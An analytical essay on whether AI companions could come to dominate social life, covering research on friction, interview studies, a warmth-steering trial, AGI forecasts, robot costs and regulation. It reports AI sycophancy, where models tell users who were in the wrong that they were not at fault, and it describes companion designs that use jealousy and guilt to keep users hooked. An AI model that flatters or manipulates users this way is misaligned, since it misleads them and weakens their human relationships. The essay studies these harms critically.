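Even if an AI companion had real feelings, some people would find it too easy to get along with. Friends and partners disagree with us, keep us waiting and sometimes turn us down, and we may value them partly for this friction. We may also value their complexity, since they have moods, aims and lives of their own that we can't choose or fully predict.

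This objection combines three claims:

1. People enjoy friction and complexity.
2. People need friction and complexity to grow, whether or not they enjoy them.
3. An AI cannot supply them.

If people enjoy friction and can't get it from an AI, many will keep choosing humans, which would limit how far AI could dominate social life. If they need friction but don't enjoy it, the limit would be much weaker, because people often avoid things they need, such as exercise. Some might notice what they were missing and make themselves see their friends, as some people make themselves go to the gym. But for the most part, the need for friction would be a reason to regret AI's dominance and wouldn't prevent it.

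### The case for friction

In *Against frictionless AI*, the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue that difficulty helps people learn, gives meaning to what they do and makes them better people. People usually take the easiest route to a goal, but they also choose hard activities such as running marathons. The essay cites research in which people found pointless tasks more meaningful when the tasks were harder. People also wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished prose that ChatGPT had helped them write. People say they prefer ease, but they rate lives full of effort as more desirable and morally better.

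Most of this evidence is about work, and some is about how people judge effort in general. It shows that people value effort, but they may still avoid it, as when someone who is proud of having written a book puts off starting the next one. So the evidence doesn't show that people will choose a difficult friend over an easy one when they're tired.

Zohar and colleagues extend the argument to relationships by suggesting that loneliness, like hunger or pain, signals that something needs attention. Loneliness gets people to contact a neglected friend or accept an invitation they would normally decline. An AI companion that soothed the feeling could remove that motivation. This would be harmful if the companion left the underlying need unmet, as chewing gum does with hunger. The trials described earlier had conflicting results on whether companions reduce loneliness at all.

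Zohar and colleagues distinguish AI from other labour-saving inventions such as washing machines and spellcheckers, which hardly anyone objects to. They argue that those inventions removed tedious friction, while AI also removes friction that teaches people something. In a friendship, the two kinds can be hard to tell apart, because someone may find a friend's criticism merely annoying and realise only a year later that it was right.

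The essay doesn't claim that everyone needs friction equally. It gives the example of an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends, who could benefit from an AI companion, and says that denying her one would be cruel. It expresses more concern about adolescents, who are still learning how to form relationships.

Claire Boine, who studies technology law at the European University Institute, makes a related argument about love in *Our relationship to chatbots* (2026), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview. She thinks people grow by loving someone so different from them that they can't be sure how that person sees the world. In her view, today's AI systems "just mirror us", so a relationship with one revolves around the user. Owning the system outright would protect the user from the company behind it, but she doesn't think it would solve this problem.

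Boine said she would change her mind if an AI were sentient, had needs of its own and could choose whether to be in the relationship. Those conditions make sense if both parties have to grow. But an AI might help its user grow without being sentient, just as people get better at chess by losing to programs that feel nothing.

Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, pointed to people's love for animals, as Levy did. Boine agreed that she finds life with her cat fulfilling. A cat gives you little feedback on your decisions, but it has its own aims and often ignores yours.

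### What users of AI partners say

*The AI Amplifier Effect* reports interviews with 30 people who had AI partners, mostly young women from a Chinese-language online community. Many of them liked the lack of friction. One man's AI girlfriend displayed her unspoken thoughts in brackets, so when he took her to an imaginary hot pot restaurant, he could see that she wanted beef tripe and order it for her. He said his ex-girlfriend had always made him guess. One woman, P8, often bullied her AI partner over trivial matters and enjoyed its constant apologies.

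P8 also said, "I can be good or bad, but AI cannot." She was talking about who controls AI partners, not complaining that they lack complexity. She thought people wanted AI to be clever but wouldn't allow it to protect itself, and she called companies' sudden changes to their models murder.

Other participants felt that something was missing. One woman said that loving a person means getting close enough to be hurt, and that choosing an AI might be a way to avoid that risk. Six of the 30 had deleted the instructions that defined their partner's character because they wanted the AI to be an independent individual. One of them had come to feel that even giving it instructions was a form of bullying.

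So some people who are happy with an AI partner still want it to have a will of its own. But interviews with people who chose AI partners can't show how common this wish is, because people who can't stand a compliant partner would mostly not have been in the study.

### People prefer an AI that takes their side

Experiments on sycophancy better test whether people like being contradicted. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first checked how often AI systems side with their users. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models tested told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

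The Decoder describes a typical example. Someone asked whether it was fine to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

The researchers then tested how people respond to this treatment. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read an AI's verdict on it. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were when the AI took their side.

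| What people rated | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +62% | +25% |
| Their willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total and reach the same conclusion.

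People seem to prefer agreement, which counts against the claim that they enjoy friction. But in the live conversations, the agreeable AI was compared with one instructed to treat people's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither was designed to respond as a good friend might, by saying that she can see why you were angry but that you should apologise anyway. There was also no neutral version, so we can't tell whether the agreeable AI made people less willing to apologise or the critical one made them more willing.

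The preference was also fairly small. In the live experiment, the 9% difference in rated quality was about half a point on a seven-point scale, so the AI that condemned people's behaviour still scored around 5 out of 7. An AI that disagreed kindly might be rated almost as highly as one that agreed.

Participants were about as likely to describe the agreeable AI as objective or fair as they were the critical one. Someone who wants honest disagreement could therefore choose a flattering companion and believe they were getting it.

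Flattery can also damage the human relationships that AI companions compete with. The agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. If a man falls out with his brother and his AI assures him that he did nothing wrong, he may put off apologising and spend more evenings with the AI. But the researchers measured only what people said they intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

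### Building the difficulty in

If people turn out to want resistance, developers can train an AI to provide it, and users can already ask for it. Greenberg tells his chatbots to be brutally honest and to argue every plausible side of a factual question before reaching a conclusion. He says this reduces the flattery but doesn't eliminate it. When someone gave the same instructions to a programming assistant, it became harshly critical of their code.

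Some people design their AI partners to be difficult. One woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* modelled hers on a man who had rejected her, and wrote in its instructions that he didn't like her. When she asked to be the AI's girlfriend, it said no, and she felt that the real man had rejected her again. Greenberg also described a woman whose demanding chatbot told her to get a tattoo representing it, which she did. She had created the chatbot, but it could edit its own memory files and so had partly shaped its own character.

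The main reply came from the commenter on Barnett's essay who said that an AI trained to be choosy to please its user would only imitate independence. *The AI Amplifier Effect* similarly contrasts a quarrel between two people, who each have an independent will, with an AI's resistance, which stays within limits its user has set or allowed. The woman whose AI partner turned her down could have deleted the line that made him do it. In Chen and Hiniker's study, the DeepSeek chatbot that turned down an 18-year-old gave in after the 18-year-old kept asking for a few days.

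This reply is convincing about independence but less so about enjoyment. People enjoy hard video games and sad novels even though someone designed the difficulty to please them. Many players could switch to an easier setting and choose not to. If people like friction because it is interesting, designed friction may satisfy them. It won't satisfy someone who wants to be loved by a person who could have refused, but that person wants authenticity more than friction.

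A company could also deny the user control by selling a companion whose opinions no instruction could override and which could end the relationship. The user could then only accept its resistance or leave, as with a difficult husband. However, the companion's character would depend on the company. This was also true for the six people who deleted their instructions, because their partners still behaved as the developers had trained them to.

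Companies have a reason to prefer friction that keeps customers, such as jealousy, which also makes users feel that they matter. One man in *The AI Amplifier Effect* said he felt guilty when his AI partner went quiet after he mentioned seeing close female friends. It might have done him more good by telling him that he talked too much about himself, but then he might have cancelled his subscription.

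Zohar and colleagues think that a moderate amount of friction is best and that too much is overwhelming. This may favour AI, because developers can adjust how much friction a companion provides, which nobody can do with a friend. Suppose the ideal level of friction is 5, and the harm from missing it grows with the square of the distance. A human friend who averages 5 but varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 2, causes an average harm of 2² = 4. An AI that provides slightly too little friction, at a steady 4, causes a harm of 1. The friend is better only if people also value unpredictability. Many probably do, up to a point, which is why complexity may be harder to replace than friction.

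### A month with a friendly model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a trial testing whether a warm and attentive AI keeps its appeal. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues trained an adjustment to the internal workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Adding it made the model joke, express emotions, talk about itself and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers created five versions, from very cold to very warm, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics.

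After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, as the warm versions had lost 0.17 points per session and the cold ones had gained 0.19. If both trends had continued at the same rates, the cold versions would have caught up after about 32 sessions, but the trial ended too soon to test this.

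People liked moderate warmth more than either coldness or extreme warmth. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was moderately warm, slightly below the level that had the strongest effects in the trial.

These results support the critics' suspicion that easy affection becomes dull. But they don't show that people missed resistance, because the cold versions weren't designed to argue or refuse. Participants may have come to appreciate a businesslike tool, and they found the warm and cold versions equally helpful. Enjoyment of the warm versions also fell only slightly, by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points out of 100 over the month.

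Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher for the warm versions than for the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warmer ones, while participants' sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

Participants' enjoyment of the warm versions faded while their attachment seemed to grow, but the evidence for growing attachment is weaker than it first appears. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. They could have been sad about losing it without having become more attached over the course of the study.

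The researchers also measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. 44% did so, with no significant difference between the warm and cold versions. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study whose participants had talked to the model only once. However, the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

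After a month, people who used the warm versions did not have measurably better mental health or social lives than those who used the cold ones. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this effect also shrank over time. Their users did come to see the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points, and believed somewhat more strongly that AI systems are conscious. If longer use strengthened these beliefs, people might become less troubled by doubts about an AI's feelings even as they enjoyed its company less.

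### Wanting without liking

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (being motivated to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a strong urge to play a machine that he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues treated sadness at the end of conversations as a sign of wanting, and ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was as a sign of liking. They then sorted participants by how their wanting and liking had changed over the month.

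| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted it more** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanted it less** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers see a sign of dependency in the 23% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less. This figure means little by itself, because about a quarter would have shown the same pattern if everyone's ratings had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When people used a warm version and also talked about personal matters, which is the closest to ordinary use of an AI companion, it was about one extra person in every 11.

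If people can want an AI's company without enjoying it much, an AI could come to dominate social life just by keeping people coming back, even if it were no better company than humans. A preference for partners who resist them would give people little protection, since someone could be bored by a companion that always agreed with them and still open the app every night.

But the distinction also helps the critics of near-total dominance. If people use something they no longer enjoy, the time they spend on it doesn't show that they prefer it to their friends. Many smokers wish they could stop, and some succeed. Smokers may also support laws that make smoking harder. People who felt the same way about their AI companions might welcome limits on them, which would be unlikely if they were happier with machines.

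Boine explains why people might find it hard to leave an AI companion. Someone who downloads a free companion app could delete it the next day without minding, and doesn't foresee how much harder this will become. Economists call such an unexpected harm to the buyer an internality. A smoker whose usual brand triples in price can switch to another, but someone who loves a particular AI character can't replace it so easily. Clearer Thinking reports her suggestions that the law could require companies to ask users to renew their agreement, or stop companies from changing the terms once users are attached.

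Developers could also make AI companions that people keep enjoying. Training on ratings of single conversations favours very friendly models. A company that collected ratings after a month of use would probably build a less gushing model. The fading appeal in this trial may therefore reflect how developers currently train AI rather than a permanent limit.

### Could people lose their tolerance for friction?

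Even if people now want some friction from their friends, they may not always want it. Getting along with others takes practice, and someone who spends most evenings with an agreeable machine gets less practice. Human company might then feel like more work, which would make the machine even more attractive and shrink the human premium.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Can Help Us Live More Deliberately* makes a general version of this argument. Every day, people have to compromise between adapting to the world and changing it to suit themselves. AI gives us fewer occasions to do this, so our ability to adapt may weaken from lack of use.

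*Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* takes a different mechanism from clinical psychology. People who avoid something frightening feel better at first, but they never find out that they could have coped with it. A student who asks an AI for help because she is afraid of her teacher's criticism doesn't learn that the criticism is bearable, so she stays afraid. On this account, her fear can persist even if she loses no skill.

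A third possibility is that people's standards change. One woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* called her AI partner her soulmate and her husband a "daily necessity". She might be as good at marriage as ever and still find her husband disappointing by comparison.

All three mechanisms are plausible, but the direct evidence for them is limited. Eight of the 30 participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* said relying on AI had made them less motivated to spend time with friends and family. One participant, P8, said she had become more selfish and got upset whenever anyone disagreed with her. She had also used an AI to simulate her dog, and then found she had less patience for cleaning up after the real one.

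Others said the opposite. One woman, who used to get irritable when customers or colleagues complained to her, said that talking these situations through with her AI partner had taught her to stay calm. Another said that her relationship with her human partner improved after the AI relieved her stress. The researchers conclude that AI amplifies people's existing tendencies. This could be true, but it is hard to test because it fits any outcome unless someone measures those tendencies beforehand. P8 suspected that she had a narcissistic personality disorder, so we can't tell how much of her selfishness came from using AI.

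The trial by Kirk and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. They combined questions about loneliness and social connections into a single score. After a month, people who used the warm versions scored 0.04 standard deviations better than people who used the cold ones, with a margin of error from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better. A large harm over that period is therefore unlikely. But the 20 sessions lasted five to ten minutes each, less than three and a half hours in total, and some devoted users spend that long with their companion in a day. The questions also didn't measure how well people cope with disagreement.

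The sycophancy experiments came closer to measuring this, because they tested whether people would apologise after a quarrel, a common way of dealing with friction. They found an effect after a single conversation, but nobody knows whether it lasts or builds up. Researchers could give people either an agreeable or a mildly argumentative companion for several months, and compare how they handled a disagreement with another person before and after.

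Age may matter. An adult who is out of practice at friendship can probably recover the skill, as people do after a lonely year in a new city, but a child who has always had an agreeable AI friend may never have learned it.

AI could also help people practise difficult conversations, for example by playing an angry sister before a phone call. But the people who need this practice most may not choose it. P8's therapist first suggested that she talk to an AI to relieve her emotions, and later advised her not to rely on it so much. P8 told the researchers she couldn't accept a neutral AI and that it had to be on her side.

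## How soon: the disagreement over timing

In *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI*, Barnett did not say when AIs would become most people's social connections, and Levy's date of 2050 was for robot marriage. Whether AI could dominate social life "within decades" depends on how soon four things happen: AI matches humans at most mental work, AI gains the social abilities that a long relationship needs, robots have humanlike bodies, and the public accepts machines as company.

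Near-total dominance could not arrive before the slowest of these developments that it needs. If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2045, the chance of having them all by then would be about 6%. The true chance of dominance by then is probably higher, because better AI would also speed up robotics, and because someone who loves a voice on a phone may not need it to have a body.

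### General ability

The best-documented long forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Its June 2026 results, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, use a demanding definition of AGI. A company must be selling a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost at most five times as much as paying the human.

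The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. People who quote the 2050 date often leave out the assumption that it happens. Multiplying the experts' chances for each date by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI doesn't become more likely than not until the late 2050s.

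The panel's results are easy to misread in other ways too. In 2025, its experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of the survey, pointed out that this was the chance that the rapid scenario would match reality better than two slower ones, not the chance that everything in it would happen. The institute agreed to correct the wording. The medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

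Some people expect AGI much sooner. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Kokotajlo, also expects fast progress. We can compare its views with the panel's using the "time horizon", a measure used by the research organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes.

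The panel's median expert expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The following month, METR reported a horizon of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At the AI Futures Project's estimated rate, the horizon would reach eight hours about six months later, around November 2026.

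The panel has underestimated AI progress before. In 2025, only 23% of its experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

But we can learn little about AI's potential as a friend from its performance in mathematics and programming. A companion doesn't need to outperform the best tax lawyers, so AI could transform social life long before it meets the institute's definition of AGI. A system that did meet the definition would probably be an excellent persuader, because the definition covers salespeople and therapists, but people might still not want it as a friend.

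### How two colleagues reached different dates

Barnett and Ege Erdil, then his colleague at Epoch AI, compared their timelines in a 2025 podcast. They chose as their milestone economic growth staying above 5% a year for a couple of years. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years away and Erdil's was about 35. Barnett was among the most optimistic people at Epoch about the speed of progress, but he thought Amodei's timeline might be about a third as long as his own.

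Both men had seen the same rapid progress in mathematics and programming, but Erdil gave it less weight because mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy. He thought most jobs depend on carrying out simple tasks competently and changing the plan when something goes wrong, and AI had improved much less at this. His example was Claude, which took about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon video game even though it had read plenty of guides to the game.

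Erdil also had a theory about which abilities machines would acquire late. If nearly all humans are about equally good at something, evolution has probably refined that ability, and it should be hard for machines to match. Humans vary much less at assembling furniture than at chess. Erdil estimated that computers needed about 100,000 times more computing power to get from the level of a club player to that of a world champion, which implies an enormous range of human ability at chess.

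Erdil's argument implies that friendship should be one of the last things AI masters, since almost everyone can do it. Yet chatbots could pass as human in a short conversation while they were still bad at simple computer tasks, possibly because they had billions of written conversations to learn from. Nobody has a similar record of how two people stay friends for 30 years, so the argument may still hold for the parts of friendship that take place outside online chat.

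Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't shorten his forecast further, since new evidence always seemed to push it in the same direction. Erdil said he hadn't changed his mind often enough to conclude that he was biased. Before he knew much about AI, he might have guessed that explosive economic growth was 200 years away, while Barnett would have said late this century. They may have started from different assumptions and then responded to the evidence in similar ways.

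Revenue had changed Erdil's view more than any other evidence. In 2023 he had thought it might take AI companies ten years to reach $30 billion or $100 billion a year. By the time of the podcast, he found OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 plausible. In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was already near $70 billion. If that is right, the measure Erdil trusted most now supports Barnett's view more than it did.

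### Memory, voice and video

Companies soon began to work on the poor long-term memory that Barnett had noted in January 2025. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had already introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, saying it replied to speech in about a third of a second on average, similar to a person in conversation. By the end of 2024, users could also show ChatGPT live video while they talked to it.

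These features make it easier to treat a chatbot as company, but they don't yet make it a reliable long-term partner. A friend who remembers your father's illness also knows when not to mention it. Chen and Hiniker's participants often quarrelled with their AI companions after an update or a memory failure, so continuity was still a problem even for people who badly wanted the relationship to work.

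It will also take time to find out whether AI friendships last. Even if a perfect companion went on sale tomorrow, nobody could have a 20-year friendship with it until 2046. Faster AI research can't shorten that wait, but people might become attached without waiting for the evidence.

### Bodies

Humanoid robots are getting cheaper quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid cost about $35,000 in 2025, and that Bank of America expects them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. The Chinese company Unitree already sells its G1 robot for $13,500, and 1X, a Norwegian start-up, rents out a household robot for $499 a month. The bank expects annual shipments of humanoids to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030.

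If shipments grew at a steady rate between those two figures, companies would ship about 2.4 million humanoids over the five years. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) had a higher estimate in October 2025 of 3.47 million sold for housework alone before 2031, though only 23 people had contributed to it. Even if they are right, fewer than one household in 500 worldwide would own one.

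Technical limits may be a bigger obstacle than price. In another Metaculus forecast, the probability that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. But in *Are humanoid robots creepy?*, Cone and McLoughlin (2025) describe one prominent prototype that still needed a person to operate it remotely, and another that fell on its face at its launch. Engineers also find hands very difficult to build. Remote operation is a particular problem for a companion robot, because a stranger would be controlling it in the owner's home.

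Brooks, a roboticist sceptical of humanoid robots, points out that the technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as domestic electricity and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. This is a good reason to doubt that robots will soon be in most homes. It applies less to companion apps, which run on phones that people already own. If people won't prefer an AI companion to a human until it can hug them, the slow spread of robots could delay near-total dominance by decades.

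### Public acceptance

Of the measures that have been forecast, daily use of AI companions comes closest to measuring acceptance. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect the share of American adults who use an AI companion every day to rise from an estimated 6% in 2025 to 10% by 2027, 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. Members of the public expect 20% by 2040. The question covered companionship, emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships, so someone who discusses a bad day with ChatGPT every evening would count.

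Other recent American figures vary with what counts as social use. Shimabukuro (2026) cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and only 4% for companionship. In May, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, but that included people who used it to amuse themselves. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 31% of the people in that 27% considered their chatbot a friend. That would be about 8% of all adults.

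Many people still know little about AI companions. In YouGov's *Younger consumers show more awareness of AI companions but comfort remains low*, only 14% of consumers said they were very or somewhat familiar with them. People are also pessimistic about AI's effect on their social lives. In a 2024 Pew survey included in the Stanford HAI report, 7% of American adults and 22% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on personal relationships over the next 20 years.

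The commenter who compared AI to nuclear power thought this kind of feeling could last. They agreed with Barnett that AI would fairly soon be able to provide better companionship than humans. But they argued that nuclear power was also better than most alternatives in the 1960s, and that the public rejected it out of a disgust at radiation that far exceeded the real danger. They expected people to feel similarly about artificial minds, at least in the short and medium term.

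The comparison has an important weakness, which is that AI companions are harder to block than nuclear power. A nuclear power station needs a government licence and neighbours who will tolerate it, so a determined minority can stop one from being built. Someone who wants an AI girlfriend only has to download an app, and can keep it secret from people who would disapprove. Public disgust might therefore keep many people away from AI companions without stopping the rest. Countries also reacted very differently to nuclear power, and France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from it.

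However, a technology can lose ground after it has spread widely, as nuclear power did. Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s, after the Chernobyl disaster had turned many people against it, and has since fallen to about 9%. A series of deaths or a huge leak of private conversations could do similar damage to AI companions. Barnett's comparison with smartphones leaves out this possibility.

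### How long adoption could take

A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how much the date depends on the speed of adoption. Suppose that 6% of adults now use an AI companion every day, and that the odds of use (users divided by non-users) double at regular intervals. The share of users would then rise from 6% to 11%, 20%, 34% and 51% over four doublings, and reach 89% after three more. Growth is fast in the middle and slow at the end, as it has been for many technologies.

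| Years for each doubling of the odds | Years from 6% to 50% | Years from 6% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 2.7 (American smartphones, 2011–2019) | 11 | 19 |
| 5 | 20 | 36 |
| 7.8 (the experts' forecast for 2030–2040) | 31 | 56 |

The smartphone row uses Pew's figures for ownership among American adults, which rose from 35% in 2011 to 81% in 2019. If AI companions spread as quickly as smartphones did, as Barnett's comparison suggests, it would take about 19 years for 90% of adults to use one daily.

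The institute's experts expect much slower growth. Their forecasts imply that the odds of an adult being a daily user will have a doubling time of about 2.5 years at first, 4.5 years between 2027 and 2030, and 7.8 years after that. If the last rate continued beyond 2040, half of adults would be daily users by about 2050, and 90% by the mid-2070s. The experts apparently expect the people who are easiest to attract to become daily users first, as in the earlier model of the human premium.

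The starting figure matters less than the rate. In 2025, 4% of British adults used AI for emotional purposes every day, and starting from that figure adds only a little over half a doubling. A ceiling on use would matter much more. If a fifth of people always refused, as in the earlier model, use would never reach 90%.

Even 90% daily use would not amount to near-total dominance, since most people watch television every day without preferring it to their families. So the calculation gives, at most, a rough earliest date.

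### Laws that could slow adoption

China has gone further than most countries in regulating AI companions. Its rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the date approached. In a December 2025 draft, China's internet regulator told companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. It also barred them from designing these services to replace social interaction or make users dependent.

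American states have mostly required warnings and safety measures. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to remind users regularly that their AI companion isn't human, and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. It also requires companies to disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to send users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue the company.

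Reminders that a companion isn't human probably won't slow adoption by adults much, because labels made little difference in the experiments on closeness. A reminder to take a break might do more, because it gives people an occasion to stop, but they can dismiss it in a second.

Limits on design could have a larger effect, since jealous messages and guilt at saying goodbye are part of what keeps people talking. If such limits stretched the time it takes the odds to double from two years to three, 50% daily use in the illustration would be 12 years away instead of 8. Rules for minors might have an even longer-lasting effect, because people who make human friends in childhood may be harder for an AI to win over as adults.

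Laws can also speed up adoption. Parents who would never let a child use an unregulated companion might allow one that a regulator had approved. And strict rules could drive the most attached users to open models, which they can run on their own computers without reminders.

### Is timing the real dispute?

The main disagreement about AI companions may not be about timing. *Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak and colleagues, examined what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast disagreed about when discussing the risks of AI, using almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's views into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared their work and produced the final version. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

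The researchers sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about causes, value judgements and definitions. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and had the models find the premises that conflicted. If people disagreed about every type of premise equally, a type that made up 20% of the premises would also make up about 20% of the disagreements. The table shows how far the debate about AI and human relationships differed from this pattern.

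| Type of premise | Difference from expected share of disagreements (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | +18.3 | +3.3 to +33.5 |
| Values | +7.8 | −4.8 to +20.6 |
| Definitions | +3.7 | −1.6 to +11.3 |
| Forecasts | −1.4 | −7.9 to +7.0 |
| Facts | −27.3 | −32.6 to −21.4 |

People disagreed about forecasts more than expected in the debates about jobs and human extinction, but not in the debate about relationships. Forecasts made up 47.8% of the underlying disagreements about jobs, compared with an expected 18.9%, and 25.7% of those about human extinction, compared with an expected 10.7%. For relationships, they made up 10.7%, close to the expected 12.1%.

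Only claims about causes were clearly overrepresented. The main causal question was whether AI companions help people who lack human company or replace the company they would otherwise have had, which researchers can test. Claims about values and definitions also made up larger shares than expected, as they would if people were arguing about what counts as a friend, but the confidence intervals for both differences include zero, so chance could explain them.

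Two of the guests disagreed about values, and a more accurate date for AGI would not have narrowed their disagreement. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, said that conversational AI can reduce loneliness and that developers can improve it by measuring how users feel. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that it could make people feel less lonely, but he thought real human interaction was preferable.

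The podcast is a narrow source, however. Its host chooses the guests, many of whom work in technology, and the relationship debate contained 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. When the researchers paired them, only about a quarter of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82% in the debate about extinction. Some episodes also predate today's AI companions by several years.

A more serious limitation is that the guests were mostly discussing whether AI companions are good for people, not whether AI will dominate social life by a particular year. A guest who thought such dominance was centuries away might never have brought it up. Claims about causes can also imply forecasts, since anyone who says "AI companions displace human partners" is probably also predicting that this will happen. The study is therefore weak evidence that timing doesn't matter to the strong claim,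 although it suggests that agreeing on a date would leave much of the argument unresolved.

Some of the disagreement in the comments on Barnett's essay also seems not to be about timing. The commenter who would seek shelter with Josie, a human friend, rather than with an equally kind AI did not say that the AI needed another ten years of development. Another commenter thought a language model's emotions could never resemble a human's, but still expected people to bring AIs fully into their social lives, and called this a mistake. But Barnett's disagreement with the commenter who mentioned nuclear power is partly about timing, because a strong aversion that faded in ten years would have very different effects from one that lasted a century.

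The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also suggests that people expect AI to affect social life before AGI arrives. When asked whether AI would make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, 68.4% of experts, 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters said worse. Those 20 years end in 2046, four years before the experts' median date for AGI.
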